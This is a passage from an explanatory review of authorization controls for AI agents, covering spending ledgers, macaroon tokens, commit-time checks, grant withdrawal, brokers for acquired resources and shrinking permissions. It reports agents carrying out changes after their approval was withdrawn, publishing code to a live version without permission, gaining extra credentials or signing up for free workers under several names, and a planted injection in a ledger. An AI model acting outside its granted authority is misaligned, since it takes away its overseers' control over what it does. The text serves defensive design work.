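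5. When the shop confirms the sale, the ledger marks the item as bought. If the shop confirms that no sale took place, the item becomes available again.

Software engineers have long used reservations and stable identifiers, but ordinary duplicate detection relies on a program repeating the same request. An agent that gets no reply may instead split the order, change its details or try another shop. The new request has a new identifier, and a second shop would have no record of the first order. The reservation can still prevent a second purchase if the ledger counts both shops' sales against the same limit.

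The reservation has to stay in place while the outcome is unknown. Releasing it too early could allow an extra purchase, and holding it indefinitely could block useful work. The surest way to resolve the uncertainty is to ask the shop what happened to the original order, but not every service can provide this information.

### A draft protocol for budgets

*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) proposes standard messages for keeping such a ledger. It is an individual's Internet-Draft, still in progress and not an adopted standard.

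The enforcement point requests a permit from a decision service before acting. If the service approves the action, it reserves the necessary budget and records the intended action before returning the permit. The enforcement point then acts and reports the outcome. A payment may draw on several budgets, such as a daily total and a limit for one supplier, and the service has to check them all before reserving any. Tools with different names can share a budget, so an agent can't spend the daily limit once by card and again by bank transfer.

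An agent that collects permits without using them can block everyone else's work. With a daily limit of 10,000 euros, two unused permits for 4,200 euros each leave only 1,600 euros. Saha therefore recommends putting a deadline on every permit that reserves money. If the deadline passes without a report, the service logs this and releases the reservation.

This rule brings back the problem of unknown outcomes. If the enforcement point sends a payment and crashes before reporting it, the service will eventually release the reservation even though the bank has already paid out the money. The draft forbids the enforcement point from repeating an action unless it can confirm that the first attempt had no effect, but another agent could still spend the released amount. It would be safer to check with the bank before releasing the reservation.

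Saha acknowledges that the protocol can limit a permit to one attempt but can't ensure that a payment happens only once. The bank has to recognize repeated requests to ensure that, and the draft suggests giving the bank an identifier derived from the permit.

### Narrowing a permission down a chain

An agent using OAuth Token Exchange has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token each time it passes on only the permissions that a subtask needs. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2017) describes a token, first presented in 2014, that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. Each holder can add restrictions, called caveats, that later holders cannot remove.

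*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons for groups of agents. In its example, a user asks for the salary of the person leading a project. An identity service creates a token for this request, number 123. The first agent restricts the token to the projects service and passes it to a manager agent. The manager agent further restricts it to reading and passes it to a database agent.

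The macaroon's signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short fingerprint. Starting with a secret key $K$ that only the identity service knows, the three steps are

$$\begin{aligned}
s_0 &= \text{HMAC}(K, \text{"request = 123"}),\\
s_1 &= \text{HMAC}(s_0, \text{"domain = projects"}),\\
s_2 &= \text{HMAC}(s_1, \text{"operation = read"}).
\end{aligned}$$

The database agent receives the three lines of text and $s_2$, but not $s_0$ or $s_1$. If it deletes the last line, it needs $s_1$ as the new signature, which it cannot practically compute from $s_2$. If it deletes the line but keeps $s_2$, the identity service recomputes the chain from $K$ and finds a mismatch.

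The agent can easily add a line, using $s_2$ as the next key. Adding "operation = delete" would gain it nothing, though, because a request has to satisfy every line. If $C_i$ is the set of requests that satisfy line $i$, then

$$C_0 \cap C_1 \cap C_2 \subseteq C_0 \cap C_1 \subseteq C_0.$$

The restriction applies only to the token the database agent received. The manager agent still has its own broader token and could pass it on by mistake.

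In tests by Veski and colleagues, narrowing a token this way was about 30 times faster than exchanging it. The identity service still has to check the token when an agent uses it, because the check requires $K$.

An unnecessary permission in the first token stays available until some agent in the chain restricts it. CAPMAS chooses that token's permissions by comparing the user's request with descriptions of the available operations. It retrieved the required set perfectly in about 90 per cent of tests and, compared with giving agents all of the user's permissions, removed 99.5 per cent of the unnecessary ones.

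Narrowing also can't enforce a total limit across branches. In the shopping example, the first agent could make two valid tokens, each with the caveat "at most one item", and the purchasing agents could again buy two items. In general, agents holding $n$ copies of a token with a limit of $L$ can spend $nL$ in total. Nobody keeps count, because agents can copy and narrow tokens without contacting the issuer. One shop could enforce the total by counting all purchases made under request 123, since every token in the chain includes that line. If the agents use two shops, the shops need a shared ledger.

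Macaroons can, however, include a third-party caveat, which makes a token usable only with proof from another service. That proof may be valid for only a few seconds. If the joinery required proof from the owner's approval service for each payment, the owner could prevent further payments by telling the service to stop issuing proofs.

### Checking at the moment of effect

A proof of authorization may be out of date after a few seconds. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service making a change also checks, in the same indivisible step, that the change is authorized. The check has five parts.

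| Part | What must be true | For a payment by the joinery |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact action | The owner hasn't withdrawn the approval |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The invoice is the version the owner saw |
| Dependencies | Any required earlier steps are complete | The bookkeeper has confirmed the delivery |
| Binding | The request matches what was approved | The account and amount are the same |
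| Eligibility | The agent may still act by this route | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

The same approval has to pass every part of the check. Suppose the owner approves an invoice, and the merchant then replaces it with one for the same amount but different timber. The owner approves the new invoice and later withdraws that approval, but forgets to withdraw the first. A careless check would allow the payment because the first approval is still live and the second matches the current invoice, even though neither approval meets both conditions.

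If $V(J,s)$ means that approval $J$ passes part $s$, the correct condition is

$$\exists J\, \forall s : V(J,s), \quad \text{not} \quad \forall s\, \exists J : V(J,s).$$

Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories, for flaws since fixed, in which a coding or personal agent did something outside its approval. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, something had changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, so they show that the problem is real but not how common it is.

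The paper also tests how agents respond when their authority changes during a task. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions held. In each run, the approval was withdrawn or another condition was altered after the agent had started. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

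| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused some requests.)

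The agents' ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. The agents couldn't have known about the other 22, so the first column reflects missing information as well as bad judgement. The notices worked well for the three stronger models, which suggests those models usually follow the rule when they know the facts. The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in only 12.

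A notice can also arrive too late. In another test, LangChain's approval feature accepted a person's approval and then ran the tool without rereading the current state. The model had no turn between the approval and the tool call, so better judgement by the model couldn't have prevented the error. LangChain carried out all 28 unauthorized changes in this test, and the commit-time check blocked all 28 in matching runs.

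In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models fixed a bug and then tried to publish the fix to the live version, after the test had silently withdrawn their permission to do so. Without a check on the grant, they published it in all 12 runs, and the code passed its tests each time. With the check, which was built to block such attempts, the agents did not publish to the live version in any of 12 runs. In 11 of them, the agent published to a staging version for which it had separate permission, as its instructions suggested, and in the other it stopped.

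The LangChain test tied each approval to the whole record, so even a change to a field the agent hadn't read led to refusals. All five models also tried to make two approved changes at once, and the first change invalidated the approval for the second.

### When the approval and the money are in different places

The joinery's approval service and its bank can't easily check an approval and make a payment in one indivisible step. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a reservation that covers only the exact payment, works once and expires soon. The bank uses up the reservation as it makes the payment.

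If the owner withdraws the approval after the service has issued the reservation, the bank can still pay until the reservation expires. For a reservation that lasts $\tau$ seconds, with both clocks accurate to within $\varepsilon$ seconds, the payment can happen at most

$$\tau + 2\varepsilon$$

seconds after the reservation was issued. A short lifetime therefore limits the damage, but legitimate payments may not finish in time. In one test with 16 workers sharing a single program, almost no requests finished within 100 milliseconds, but nearly 99 per cent finished within a second. Giving each worker its own program, on cloud machines, raised the share that finished within 100 milliseconds to about 96 per cent.

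Longer lifetimes don't help when all the workers try to change the same record. The first change gives the record a new version number, which invalidates the other 15 reservations. Only one request in 16 succeeded, even with a ten-second limit.

### What withdrawal can stop

How much the owner can still prevent depends on how far the payment has got.

| Stage | What withdrawing the grant does | What may still happen |
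|---|---|---|
| The agent hasn't sent the order | Stops the payment, if the enforcement point checks the current grant | An unexpired reservation may still work |
| The agent has sent the order, but the outcome is unknown | Blocks a retry | The bank may complete the original order |
| The bank has paid | Blocks later payments | The money has gone, unless someone returns it |

The enforcement point must check the grant's current state before the agent sends an order. Under Saha's draft, a person can approve a pending action, but the decision service must evaluate the action again before it runs. If someone has used the emergency stop, or "kill switch", in the meantime, the service must refuse.

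Once the agent has sent the order, withdrawing the agent's credential doesn't cancel the order. That requires the bank's cooperation, and services differ in what they support. One may let a customer cancel a pending order, another may only report whether the order went through, and a third may only detect duplicates. Zhou and Zhang suggest basing the recovery rules on what each service supports. Until someone learns the outcome, the ledger should record the money as possibly spent, even though the grant no longer exists.

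After the payment, the owner can ask for a refund, but the merchant may refuse or have already spent the money. Disclosures are harder to undo, because nothing can make a recipient forget a customer list. Withdrawing the agent's access to the list prevents it from reading the list again but doesn't remove copies from its context or files. Saha warns against treating an action as reversible if undoing it depends on a party the organisation doesn't control.

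Withdrawal also has to reach any agents that the first agent has delegated work to. If both the owner and the bookkeeper have authorized the same email agent, withdrawing the owner's grant shouldn't necessarily stop the bookkeeper's work. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that keeps a map of who authorized whom. It removes one link at a time and lets an agent continue while at least one independent chain of authorization remains valid. After the owner withdraws, the email agent would have to stop using anything that only the owner had authorized.

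### Accounts and keys obtained along the way

An agent can also gain authority while it works, by opening accounts, renting computers or obtaining new keys. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The purchase passes every check because the price is right, the order matches the permission and the provider delivers. But the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks, which give the agent far more authority than anyone intended.

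A spending limit can't prevent this, since some resources cost nothing. In another of their examples, an agent allowed only one active worker signs up for four free workers under different names. A refund doesn't help either if the credential still works after the money comes back.

Zhu and Wang therefore separate buying a resource from being allowed to use it. A broker outside the agent quarantines each new resource and queries the provider for what the resource can do, rather than relying on the order's description. The broker activates the resource only if those capabilities fit the original grant. It then holds the resource's credential and checks each later use.

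The broker also checks the new resource together with everything the agent already has. A grant can forbid an agent to have both permission to read sensitive data and permission to publish online, even if each may be harmless by itself. The broker counts resources by who actually controls them, so a controller can't get extra allowances by using several names.

In the researchers' tests, the reference version accepted all 20 acceptable sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test with real software containers, two acceptable cases succeeded and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized start. The researchers specified the cases themselves, so the results show that the system applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules cover everything an agent might acquire.

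The design depends on providers giving complete and truthful information about what they deliver. The researchers divided five outside sources into 32 parts and found that no single part contained everything the activation check needs. Without that information, the broker must keep a resource in quarantine or assume the worst about it, which could make the system frustrating to use.

### Permissions that shrink and recover

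An agent's permissions may also need to shrink because of what it has read. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network company Cloudflare, proposes that what an agent has already done during a task can only reduce what it may do next. If $G_t$ is the set of permissions after step $t$, then

$$G_{t+1} \subseteq G_t \subseteq G_0.$$

In the paper's example, a finance agent collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to colleagues. At first, the agent may also open support cases with the processor. When it requests the report, the software withholds it until every enforcement point has removed the agent's access to the processor and its support desk. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. When the agent tries to do this, the software blocks it.

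The restrictions must take effect before the agent receives the report. Otherwise, the agent could send the data out first. The remaining output is also limited to a fixed form with totals and a status, so the agent can't put the account history into the summary.

No one can restore the lost permissions during the task. If the agent needs to open a support case, someone has to authorize a new task. If that task receives the protected data, it starts with the same restrictions, unless an authorized step has cleared the data for wider use. This is safer than asking a busy owner to lift the restriction, but it will also block harmless work when the rules are too broad. Silverlock presents an architecture and an example but does not measure how often that would happen.

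The model assumes that each task runs under one fixed authority. This assumption fails when two colleagues share an agent but only one of them may see revenue data. An answer based on that data could leak it to the other colleague, but limiting the agent to the permissions they share would make it less useful to the one with access. Silverlock considers this problem unsolved.

Other restrictions can reasonably be temporary. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes making an agent's permissions depend on current evidence that it can use them safely. For example, a trading agent might have passed its tests in a calm market. If the market becomes volatile, those tests are no longer good evidence of how it will behave, so the system might lower its trading limit or require a person's approval. The system can restore the permissions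 once there is suitable evidence again, but never beyond a ceiling set by the principal.

The system numbers each state of the agent's permissions. Suppose it authorizes an order under number 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the trading limit, and the number becomes 42. When the order reaches the enforcement point, the numbers don't match, so the order needs a new decision. A system that checked only for policy edits and withdrawn credentials would have let the order through, because neither had occurred.

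Cloudflare's rule and Shajari's suit different reasons for reducing an agent's permissions. A volatile market can become calm again, but an agent can't reliably forget a confidential report it has read. Restoring permissions is also safe only if the agent can't produce the required evidence itself, since otherwise it could get its limit raised back to the maximum. Shajari tested the approach in one simulated trading system, where it reduced and restored permissions as specified and rejected outdated orders. The tests don't show how well anyone could judge which evidence justifies a higher limit in a real market.
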